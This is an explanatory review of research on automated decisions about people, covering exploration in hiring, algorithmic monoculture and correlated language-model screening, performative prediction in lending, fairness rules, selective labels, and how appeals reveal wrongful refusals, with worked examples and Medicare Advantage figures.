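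To cover the whole pool, the researchers gave more weight to interviewees of a kind that recruiters seldom chose. If recruiters interview one in 20 people with a certain profile, that person counts for all 20. The estimates in the table use this method, called inverse propensity weighting. It works only if the person interviewed is typical of the other 19, which would be false if recruiters chose that person for some merit missing from the data. The assumption is plausible here because recruiters never met the applicants and had little information that the researchers lacked, apart from details such as the name of a university.

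The company also assigned applicants to screeners at random, so Li and colleagues could compare strict screeners with lenient ones. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If screeners could spot hidden merit, the applicants chosen by strict screeners should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Li and colleagues also studied borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient screener. Those with high scores from the exploring algorithm got the job more often than those with low scores, and more of them were Black or Hispanic.

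This is good evidence that the recruiters overlooked strong applicants, but weaker evidence that exploration corrects mistakes over time, because the algorithms could learn only about people whom recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploring algorithm selected 50 theater majors and recruiters had interviewed 5 of them, it received only those 5 outcomes. Neither algorithm showed signs of learning over the 16 months. In a simulation, Li and colleagues made Black applicants steadily stronger until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring algorithm soon selected many more of them, while the ordinary one took much longer because it interviewed so few. The study also measures quality by the company's own hiring decisions, so any bias in the interviews carries over into the results.

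### Costs, fairness and danger

With exploration, this company made about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than with the ordinary algorithm. Exploration still produced far more hires than the recruiters did, so a company that currently relies on recruiters could explore and still get more hires than it does now. A company that already uses a good predictive model would get worse results at first. Li and colleagues add that exploration brings little benefit if the training data are already rich and applicants do not change much.

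The people who bear the risks of exploration may not be the ones who benefit. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, by Hedden and Raghavan (2026), illustrates this with car buyers, none of whom wants a car that is probably worse so that later customers can learn from it. A recruiter who must fill a post this month has the same reason to avoid a candidate who is probably worse. When a bank approves a loan as an experiment, the borrower also bears some of the risk, since a default leaves them with a debt and a damaged credit record. An unsuccessful interview harms an applicant much less, so exploration is easier to justify in hiring than in lending.

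Random selection can also seem unfair to a stronger applicant who loses a place to a weaker one. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to a good should have equal chances of getting it, and people with unequal claims should have chances in proportion to their claims. They find the second part far from obvious, because perhaps the good should go to those with the strongest claims. But this assumes the institution knows whose claims are strongest, and selective labels are a reason to doubt that it does.

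An uncertainty bonus avoids the lottery, since two applicants with the same features get the same score. But if race is one of the features, the algorithm treats people differently by race, which may be illegal. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24% to 14%, still higher than among the recruiters' choices, and the estimated hire rate fell only slightly.

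Exploration is hardest to defend where a wrong approval could be dangerous, as when a parole board releases someone who then commits a violent crime. Jiang and colleagues list predicting reoffending among the applications of their theory, but their measure of loss does not limit how bad the outcome of a single decision can be. An institution could set a maximum risk above which it never explores, or begin with a less dangerous version of the approval, such as a small loan or a supervised release. Where cases already go at random to strict and lenient officials, it could also learn from the lenient officials' approvals how borderline cases turn out, without running an experiment. Appeals can supply some of the missing outcomes too. None of these methods provides much evidence about people far below the threshold, and if approving them might lead to deaths, the institution may have to accept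 not knowing which of those rejections were wrong.

### Acceptance elsewhere

Someone who is refused a loan by one bank may get one from another and repay it. If the repayment appears in a shared credit record, the first bank can discover its mistake at no cost. Employers rarely get this kind of evidence because they do not usually follow the careers of people they turned down.

If many institutions use one model, this evidence can disappear. The bank in the earlier example made ten trial loans and had a 12% chance of wrongly giving up on the group. If five such banks each make their own ten loans, the chance that all five wrongly give up at that point is about 1 in 40,000. If they share a model built on a single set of ten loans, the chance is 12%. The average number of banks that wrongly refuse the group is the same in both cases, but when the shared model is wrong, all five refuse it and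 none makes the loans that would reveal the error.

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. The term comes from farming, where a field planted with a single crop can fail all at once. The debate about it has mostly concerned exclusion, an objection Hedden and Raghavan trace through several works. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan described the common worry that a shared algorithm could lock some applicants out of a whole market. In 2022, Creel and Hellman warned of "algorithmic leviathans", and Bommasani and co-authors warned that shared models could "institutionalize systemic exclusion". Creel later argued that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably object if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to randomize some of its screening, which would also supply some of the missing outcomes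 for people the algorithm would have rejected.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture excludes more people. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. When two firms use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. Separate algorithms can also leave good people out, because someone whom every firm ranks second may get no offer. This argument is convincing for jobs but less so for loans, because banks often approve everyone above a threshold instead of filling a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed thresholds, an applicant has a better chance when the algorithms differ.

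In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each choose between their own hiring algorithm and a more accurate shared one. Each firm does better by choosing the shared algorithm, but together they can end up with weaker employees than if both had used their own, because two independent assessments contain more information than one.

Hedden and Raghavan call the failure to explore "perhaps the most compelling" objection to monoculture, and they tested it in a simulation. A thousand people chose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, and each took the option with the better record so far. The combined results identified the better option more reliably when people were divided into groups with separate records than when everyone saw the same record. Early bad luck can make the better option look worse, so that people stop choosing it, but this is less likely to happen in every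 group than in one shared record. The simulation pooled all the groups' results at the end, so in practice the benefit depends on someone collecting them.

A monoculture could avoid this if its shared algorithm explored deliberately or combined the assessments of many different algorithms. In another of Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms selected better candidates when they shared an average of all their estimates than when each firm used its own. A firm can also profit by finding good people whom its competitors overlook, though it needs an independent source of information to recognize them.

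### How often different models reject the same person

In hiring data from the vendor pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company, so a rejection at one firm could guarantee a rejection at another. They also used the vendor's software to test 939 real applicants against 495 models, simulating applications that nobody had made. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people do not apply everywhere, and when the researchers simulated a realistic range of positions, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. The study did not measure applicants' quality, so it cannot show how many of these repeated rejections were mistakes.

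Employers now also screen applicants with large language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), tests whether employers' decisions become independent when they use different models. Twenty models from five companies rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers then simulated a market in which 20 firms advertise the same job and each interviews the top quarter of its ranking. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would choose the same quarter. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20% got none.

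Some of those applicants were probably poor matches for the job, and good models should agree about them. To separate shared errors from shared accuracy, Kim and colleagues compared some of the models' ratings with their own. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The human ratings are subjective, but this suggests that better models will not make employers' decisions independent again.

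When Kim and colleagues let firms compete for applicants, having all the firms share one model had some advantages. People who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because a person with one offer usually had several. People who could not apply widely were also at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one about doubled the chance of getting a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms' rankings were unrelated. However, the applicants whom human raters considered strongest were less likely to find a job under a shared model than when firms used different language models.

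*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines where the agreement comes from. The researchers gave ten open models a job advertisement and two invented applicants, and asked which one to call for an interview. They ran each comparison 20 times, and created versions that changed the name or graduation date to signal a different race, gender or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded.

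The rate was 5.6% for base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 17.3% after post-training, which trains a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Much of the increase seems to reflect better judgment, because the post-trained models' choices depended more on how well an applicant's skills and experience matched the job. But these models were also more biased against older applicants. Their exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age.

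Neither study measures hiring at real companies. Kim and colleagues used models released by the end of 2024, and Bone and colleagues used models small enough to run on a single processor. A single employer cannot measure the overlap because it sees only its own rejections. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators audit how closely different firms' biases match. A vendor that screens for many employers may already have the necessary records, as pymetrics did. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that public agencies use their investigative powers to obtain such records.

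## When does repeated retraining amplify a disparity, and when does it settle or shrink?

Even a lender that learned the outcome of every application could end up with a misleading model, because its decisions change the borrowers as well as the records. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this effect. It writes D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results when an institution acts on a model with parameters θ. Each model produces its own distribution, whereas standard machine learning assumes that the distribution is the same whichever model is in use. Retraining on the latest data produces another model, which changes the data again. What happens to a gap between groups depends on whether this process settles, and where.

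### A lender that raises its own losses

Suppose a lender predicts its average loss on every $1,000 it lends and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. If it charged nothing extra for risk, the average loss would be $10. But higher interest makes default more likely, so each dollar of predicted loss adds s dollars to the actual loss:

average loss = 10 + s × prediction.

Each retraining sets the new prediction to the average loss under the old one. With s = 0.5 and a first prediction of 10, the loss is 15, so the next prediction is 15, which produces a loss of 17.5. The process stops when the prediction equals the loss it produces. Solving p = 10 + sp gives p = 10/(1 − s), which is 20 here. Each round multiplies the distance from this resting point by s, so s is the growth factor g from the first section. If s is above 1, the predictions move further away each time.

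| s | First four predictions ($) | Resting point ($) | Final gap between two groups that would lose $10 and $12 without a surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | 6.67 | $1.33 |
| 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | $2 |
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 | $4 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | 100 | $20 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | none | grows without limit |

A negative s means acting on the prediction helps prevent the outcome, as when patrols deter burglaries. A lender could likewise help prevent defaults by offering risky borrowers smaller installments instead of higher interest.

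The last column shows that a loop can settle and still amplify a disparity. With s = 0.5, a real difference of $2 between the groups doubles and then stays at $4. With s = −0.5, it shrinks by a third. Retraining on complete data eventually removes a difference that exists only in the first model, as long as s is between −1 and 1. For example, if both groups would lose $10 but the first model predicts $10 for one and $14 for the other, the gap goes from $4 to $2 to $1 and so on toward zero when s = 0.5. A positive s still enlarges real differences, however, and retraining can create a difference between identical groups if one is more sensitive to interest rates. With s = 0.5 for one group and 0.6 for the other, their losses settle at $20 and $25.

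Settling can take a long time. With s = 0.9, predictions that start at $10 need 43 retrainings to come within a dollar of $100. A lender that retrained once a year would see its losses rise for decades and could not easily tell this loop from one that never settles.

### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single resting point if

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
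- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, which scores the model's errors. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best model.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss function can change as the parameters or the data change.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so the condition makes them converge. A small shift in the data can move the best model much further when the loss has a nearly flat minimum than when the minimum is sharp. In the lending example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 2 and ε is the absolute value of s, so the condition is that s lies between −1 and 1.

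The theorem covers the worst case, so some loops settle even when ε is too large. But Perdomo and colleagues show with counterexamples that dropping any one of the assumptions removes the guarantee. In one example, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. The hospital readmission forecasts in the first section could cycle similarly. Once follow-up care has prevented readmissions, the retrained model forecasts fewer of them, and the hospital withdraws the care. The threshold causes the problem in both cases, because a tiny change in the prediction can cause a large change in the outcome. Automated decision systems routinely use thresholds, so it isn't safe to assume that they meet the condition.

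### Stable, accurate and wrong

Once the lender predicts an average loss of $20, its actual average loss is also $20. Retraining then produces the same model, and an audit that compares predictions with outcomes finds no error. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. But the lender's own interest rates cause half of that loss, and the lender charges those rates because of a risk they helped create. Because the model influences the outcomes it is tested against, neither its stability nor its measured accuracy shows that the decisions were right.

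The lender cannot learn this from its records if every borrower paid the same surcharge. It would need to vary its decisions, for example by charging a random sample of borrowers the rate that goes with a predicted loss of $10. It would then lose an average of $15 per borrower in that sample, instead of $20. From this difference, the lender could calculate that s is 0.5 and that the loss without any surcharge would be $10.

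Searching directly for the model with the smallest error after deployment does not solve the problem either. Perdomo and colleagues call this model the performative optimum. It is the same as the stable model in the lending example, but not in every case. One version of their coin-flip example has two kinds of people, whose chances of some outcome are 70% and 30% if nobody acts on a prediction. Acting on a prediction moves the chance further from 50%, by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. Retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which match the resulting chances. Yet predictions of 83% and 17% have a smaller average squared error, even though the true chances are then 77% and 23%. The exaggerated predictions push people toward the extremes, where their outcomes are easier to predict, so a developer who cared only about error would have a reason to exaggerate.

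### Groups that leave

Retraining can also amplify a disparity by changing who remains in the data, as when people with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled this with one equation for each group:

users next round = users now × ν(R) + b.

R is the group's average loss, which measures how badly the service works for that group. ν(R) is the share of its users who stay, which falls as R rises, and b is the number of newcomers. Each round, the developer retrains the model to minimize the average loss over all current users, so a larger group has more influence on the model.

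In their simplest example, the service chooses one setting for everybody. The ideal setting is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and a user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. If the groups are the same size, the service chooses 0 and each user has a loss of 1. Suppose a share e^(−R) of users with loss R stays, which is 37% here, and equal numbers of newcomers join both groups. This arrangement is fair and would last indefinitely if nothing disturbed it.

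But if chance makes one group slightly larger, the setting moves toward that group's ideal. More of its members then stay, and more of the other group leave. A small imbalance grows by about 10% per round, until the setting is almost ideal for one group and the other has a loss of 4, at which only 2% of its users stay. In general, Hashimoto and colleagues show that a fair balance among k equal groups is unstable if

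ρ > k(1 − ν)/(−ν′),

where ρ measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users affects the groups' losses, and −ν′ is how fast the share who stay falls as the loss rises. In the example, ρ is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4.

The same equation can also restore balance. If the share of users who stay is e^(−2R), only 14% remain each round when the groups are equal, and most users are newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from each group. A small imbalance then shrinks by about a third per round, although a large one would still grow. Whether departures amplify a disparity depends on how many new users arrive as well as how many leave.

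Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began with similar, high accuracy for two groups of 1,000 users. Random fluctuations upset this balance, and in most runs one group's accuracy dropped quickly after about 300 rounds. They then replaced ordinary training with distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss under the least favorable reweighting of the data allowed by a set limit. In effect, it ignores cases with small losses and gives extra weight to those with the largest. The developer must guess the size of the smallest group but does not need to know who belongs to it. In the simulation, this method kept accuracy at about 80%.

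The researchers also tested the method on people, using software that suggests the next word of a tweet. About 1,000 online workers retyped tweets in African-American or standard American English, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the software. For African-American English, which the researchers treated as the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who said they would keep using the software from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard English. The researchers simulated the later rounds from these answers, so they did not observe anyone leaving over time.

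This remedy does not suit all automated decisions about people. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people with the largest losses may not be those who have suffered discrimination. It also treats outliers as a neglected group, so bad data can distort its results. And many people cannot leave a system that serves them badly; someone who depends on a benefit, for example, will stay in the data however wrong the formula is.

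### Fairness rules that help or harm

A lender could respond to a disparity by adopting a fairness rule, such as approving the same share of each group. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how such rules affect the people they are meant to protect. In the model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, while people who get no loan keep the same score. A rule is considered to help a group if it raises the group's average score more than the bank's usual policy would.

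Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 75. A loan then raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 60%. The bank in the previous section earned $300 on a repaid loan and lost $700 on a default, so it needs a 70% chance to break even. People between 60% and 70% would gain from a loan on average, but the bank refuses them. Now take a disadvantaged group of 100 people, of whom 20 have an 80% chance of repaying, 20 have a 65% chance, and 60 have a 50% chance. If the bank always lends to the strongest applicants first, the results are:

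| Share of the group that gets loans | Average change in the group's credit score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +5.00 |
| 40% | +6.25 |
| 60% | +3.75 |
| 80% | +1.25 |
| 100% | −1.25 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. Lending to between 20% and 50% of the group raises its average score more than the bank's own policy would. Between 50% and 90%, the average score still rises, but by less than under the bank's own policy, a result they call relative harm. Above 90%, the average score falls.

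A rule requiring equal approval rates can put the group anywhere on this curve. The bank will choose the most profitable common rate, which will be close to its preferred rate for everyone else if the disadvantaged group is a small part of its business. If the bank would lend to 60% of the larger group, the rule could reduce the smaller group's average gain from 5 points to nearly 3.75.

Another rule, equal opportunity, requires the bank to approve the same share of would-be repayers in each group. It can be more cautious than requiring equal approval rates, and Liu and colleagues give conditions under which it helps while equal approval rates do harm. But if the disadvantaged group has a few excellent borrowers and many very risky ones, the bank may already approve a larger share of would-be repayers in that group than in the other. Equalizing the shares can then reduce lending to the disadvantaged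 group.

The bank's own policy never lowers the average score in this model, because the bank stops lending before loans become harmful to borrowers. This assumes that the bank's loss from default, relative to its gain from repayment, is larger than the borrower's. A lender that made money from late fees might not meet that assumption. The case for fairness rules is also stronger if the bank underestimates the group, because it then lends too little, leaving more room for extra loans to help.

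Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead limit the profit it is willing to give up and maximize the group's score gain within that limit. In the example, it would lend to the 20 people with a 65% chance and then stop, at an expected cost of $1,000. The bank would need a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers, which it may not have if it has never lent to such people. Their analysis covers only one round of lending, and they warn that over longer periods, changes in the economy may matter more than the bank's decisions.

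The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cites Mishler and Dalmasso's finding that a model can satisfy a fairness rule in training and break it after deployment, because the population has changed. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) describes research in which standard fairness penalties failed under performative prediction, while mechanisms designed for repeated retraining worked.

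### Loops that narrow a gap

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the cost of fairness to a lender can disappear once borrowers have responded, although fairness usually appears to lose money when the lender compares policies on past data. Suppose an applicant has a 68% chance of repaying, just below the bank's threshold, and a loan to them loses $20 on average. If they repay it, their chance of repaying the next loan rises to 76%, and that loan earns the bank $60 on average. Since the applicant repays the first loan 68% of the time, the expected gain from the second is about $41, more than the $20 lost on the first. If the bank refuses the first loan, the applicant stays at 68% and the bank earns nothing.

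Valdrighi and colleagues compare policies that weight fairness differently, each the best available compromise between cost and fairness on the original data. They prove a result for cases where accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that person less costly to the lender than a refusal would. In these cases, for every policy with little or no weight on fairness, some fairer policy later does at least as well on both cost and fairness, and better on at least one. This holds when the fairness goal is to reduce the burden on the worst-off group. If the goal is equality between groups, the lender may also refuse more people in the advantaged group, so the gain from the disadvantaged group must outweigh the loss from the advantaged one. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the other, or the gap could reopen in the opposite direction.

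Using US credit scores for white and Black consumers, the researchers found that policies with small weights on fairness did worse than fairer ones when the lender's costs came only from the loans it made. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed how much repayment or default would change them. They also counted only costs after the scores had changed, which leaves out the loss on the first loans. That loss is small for applicants just below the threshold but grows quickly for weaker ones.

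The result is less reassuring if the lender judges its decisions by predictive accuracy. A borderline applicant is hard to classify, but after a default the same person has a lower score and is easier to reject correctly. Accuracy can therefore improve because people have become worse off. A lender would need to track borrowers' scores or finances to know whether the loop had helped them.

Feedback loops can also ease a well-known conflict between fairness measures. Suppose 50% of one group would repay a loan and 20% of another, and a model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. The error rates are equal, but 80% of approved borrowers in the first group repay, compared with 50% in the second. No imperfect model can equalize both the error rates and the repayment rates among approved borrowers while the groups' underlying repayment rates differ.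 *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) discusses work by Somerstep, Ritov and Sun in which an institution uses its decisions to bring the underlying rates together, which removes the conflict. The paper adds that this kind of reform relies on treating the groups differently, which needs its own justification.

### Retraining with missing outcomes

The convergence theorem assumes that the institution sees the outcome for everyone, including the people it rejects. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, dropped this assumption and found that retraining can fail badly even if decisions have no effect on the population.

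In their example, every applicant would repay. A common kind makes up 90% of applicants and a rare kind makes up 10%. The model has a single weight that lowers the common kind's scores and raises the rare kind's by the same amount. With complete data, the best permitted weight is zero, and the bank approves everyone. But if the bank starts with any positive weight, it approves only the rare kind. Because all of them repay, a larger weight fits the bank's data better, and retraining moves the weight to the largest value allowed. The bank then rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while its records contain no errors.

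The proposed remedy is to keep rejected applicants in the training data and assume the worst about their unknown outcomes, within limits set by the outcomes of similar accepted applicants. Suppose accepted applicants with a score of 620 repay 75% of the time, and the chance of repayment changes by at most 0.2 percentage points for each point of score. An applicant with a score of 600 must then have a chance of repayment between 71% and 79%. The model trains on the real outcomes for accepted applicants and on the least favorable case in this range for rejected ones.

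This does not guarantee that retraining settles, but it keeps the model within a fixed distance of the stable model that complete data would produce. If κ is the largest error that the missing outcomes can cause in one retraining, the long-run distance is at most

κ/(1 − εβ/γ).

The formula has the same form as 10/(1 − s) because each round passes on part of the previous error. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the final error can be twice the error from one round, and if it is 0.9, the final error can be ten times as large. Missing outcomes therefore matter most in systems whose decisions strongly affect people.

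In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants per round and 400 retrainings, this method came closer to the stable model than the alternatives did. Adding data collected under earlier models was hardly better than training on accepted applicants alone. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed they already knew how fast the chance of repayment could change with the score. A bank cannot learn this from the applicants its model accepts. When the researchers estimated it, they used a small group accepted at random, so the method reduces the need for random approvals but does not eliminate it. The method also aims only for a stable model, which can be as misleading as the lender's prediction of $20.

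### Applicants who adapt

People also change their applications to suit the model, like the borrowers mentioned earlier who open extra credit lines to raise their scores. Perdomo and colleagues simulated such borrowers, and their convergence condition applies here too, with ε measuring how easily people can change their features. Retraining can settle if those changes are hard enough to make. Language models have made one kind of change very easy, because an applicant can now rewrite a résumé or cover letter in seconds.

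Employers who screen with language models may reward applicants who use the same model to write their résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common, had several models rewrite them, and asked the models to choose between versions. Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

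When all the applicants use language models, the effect is smaller. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine of those models score them from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by the most favored model scored 0.45 points above average and letters by the least favored scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. In the worst combination of models, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates still lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. Two small models that run free on a laptop did worst, so applicants who cannot pay for a better one may be at a disadvantage.

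Xu and colleagues warn that a preference like this could become locked in over repeated hiring cycles, as applicants copy the winning style until it fills the applicant pool. This is plausible, but neither study followed a real market over time. The advantage could also disappear, because nobody gains from using the favored model once everyone uses it. Employers would then learn less about applicants from their letters. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert's research on Freelancer.com, which found that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often when AI made written applications uninformative.

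Human evaluators can have the opposite effect. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy that prohibited AI writing. Using detection software, they estimated that 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, up from almost none in 2022. The essays had become better written, but in the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points relative to similar applicants. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 such essays on average, for a total penalty of about 3.5 points. The comparison adjusts for some 400 variables, but the two groups may still differ in unmeasured ways.

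The admissions office did not run detection software, so the penalty probably came from readers' own suspicions. In a separate test, staff comparing an AI-written essay with a human one would have identified the AI-written one about 70% of the time, and they gave lower ratings to essays they suspected. The share of applicants using AI still rose by around 20 percentage points a year, although a penalty should discourage the practice. Applicants could not see the penalty, and those who were rejected could not know that an essay was part of the reason.

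## What can an appeal correct that retraining cannot?

Retraining changes how a system treats future applicants but leaves old decisions as they were, and it uses only the kinds of information the system already records. An appeal can reopen an old decision and bring in facts the system never had. A successful appeal also reveals a wrongful refusal, which an institution would otherwise miss if it sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts.

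### Remedy, new facts and evidence

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its records confuse her with someone of the same name who has large debts. If she proves the mistake on appeal, the bank can approve the loan. Retraining the model would probably not help her, even with perfect data on everyone else, because the false debts would still be in her file when she applied again.

An appeal can also overturn a refusal by adding new facts when nothing in the file is wrong. Take 100 applicants with identical features, 60% of whom would repay. The bank needs 70% to break even, so it refuses them all. But 25 of them have a contract for a permanent job, which the application form doesn't ask about. Those 25 have a 90% chance of repaying, and the other 75 have a 50% chance. If the bank earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, as in the earlier example, lending to the 25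 would earn it $5,000 on average. An appeal lets those applicants show the contract, whereas retraining on the same features will keep producing the correct average of 60%, however much data the bank collects.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call such facts overruling evidence. They argue that a bank, by its own standards, should accept this evidence, because the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and beliefs about who will repay should rest on all the available evidence.

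Appeals can also provide evidence about the system, depending on what the bank does with the results. If several people win by showing job contracts, the bank can add a question about contracts to its form so that later applicants won't need to appeal. If staff approve each loan without recording why, those applicants get their loans but the bank learns nothing.

### Why most wrongful refusals stand

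Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 5% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 40 people get the right decision and 960 wrongful refusals stand. Perfect reviewers would raise the number of corrections only to 50, whereas doubling the appeal rate would raise it to 80 at the same success rate.

An operator who divides the 40 reversals by the 10,000 refusals will conclude that the error rate is 0.4%, when it is 10%. The share of appeals that succeed can instead overstate the error rate. If 90 of the 9,000 people whose refusals were correct also appeal, and all of them lose, then 40 of 140 appeals succeed, or 29%.

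The operator can get a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of all refusals, appealed or not. A sample of 400 should contain about 40 wrongful refusals, which would put the error rate between roughly 7% and 13%. This optimistically assumes that the reviewers recognize every error.

### Retraining on appeal outcomes

An operator might instead use the appeals as training data, labeling each reversal as a wrongful refusal and every other refusal as correct. This biases the labels if some groups appeal more than others. In the example below, the system makes the same number of errors in two groups, but people wrongly refused in group A are four times as likely to appeal as those in group B.

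| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 40 (8%) | 10 (2%) |
| Successful appeals (80%) | 32 | 8 |
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate according to the reversals | 0.64% | 0.16% |

In the new training data, refusals in group A look four times as likely to be wrong. Suppose that for each reversal, the retrained model avoids ten similar errors in the same group the next year. Group A will then have 180 wrongful refusals and group B will have 420. Both groups benefit, but retraining has created a disparity. If the number of approvals is fixed, as when an agency has a limited budget, some of group A's gains may come from refusing more people in group B. Removing group membership from the data may not prevent this, because other features often reveal it.

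The operator could correct the bias by giving more weight to reversals from the group that appeals less, as Li and colleagues did for applicants whom recruiters seldom interviewed, if it knew how often wrongly refused people in each group appeal. Dividing group A's 32 reversals by its rate of 8%, and group B's 8 reversals by its rate of 2%, gives 400 wrongful refusals in each group. But the operator does not know who was wrongly refused, so it sees only the appeal rate among everyone it refused. If 2% of the correctly refused people in each group also appeal, that rate is 2.6% for group A and 2.0% for group B, and the same calculation gives about 1,230 wrongful refusals in group A and 400 in group B. A random sample from each group avoids the problem because it does not depend on who appeals.

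Improving the model, by contrast, can help people who never appeal. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor replaced simple formulas and manual adjustments with a machine-learning model. The old system had valued cheaper homes too highly relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes paid too much tax. The new model removed about half of this distortion in Chicago in 2021, but it brought no such gain in the suburbs. Appeals could have undone the improvement, because owners of expensive homes can save more tax by appealing. But the results were nearly identical when Liu used the values after appeals.

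### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans within Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers older people. Almost all members need prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must agree in advance to pay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the latest market-wide figures. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

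These percentages imply about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials. Even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, the appeal figures alone show only that the error rate is between 9% (if every unappealed denial was correct) and 98% (if every one was wrong).

Appeal and reversal rates also vary widely between insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials, while members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9%. Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed denials, and Centene reversed 95.5%. The overall appeal rate has risen from 7.5% in 2019.

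Figures for 2025 are available only for the largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest in Medicare Advantage denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. Because these figures cover fewer insurers than the 2024 figures and leave out urgent requests, they do not show that reversals have become less common. A new federal rule requires insurers to publish these percentages but not the underlying counts, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% may have received no appeals.

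Many appeals may succeed because they supply missing facts, not because the insurer misjudged the evidence it had. RealClearHealth's *Prior Authorization* (2025) cites a survey by AHIP, the insurers' trade association, in which incomplete medical documents accounted for 86% of initial denials but only 34% of final ones. The survey comes from the industry, but KFF also considers missing documents a possible explanation for reversals. If missing paperwork causes most denials, many patients who never appeal are probably also denied care they qualify for.

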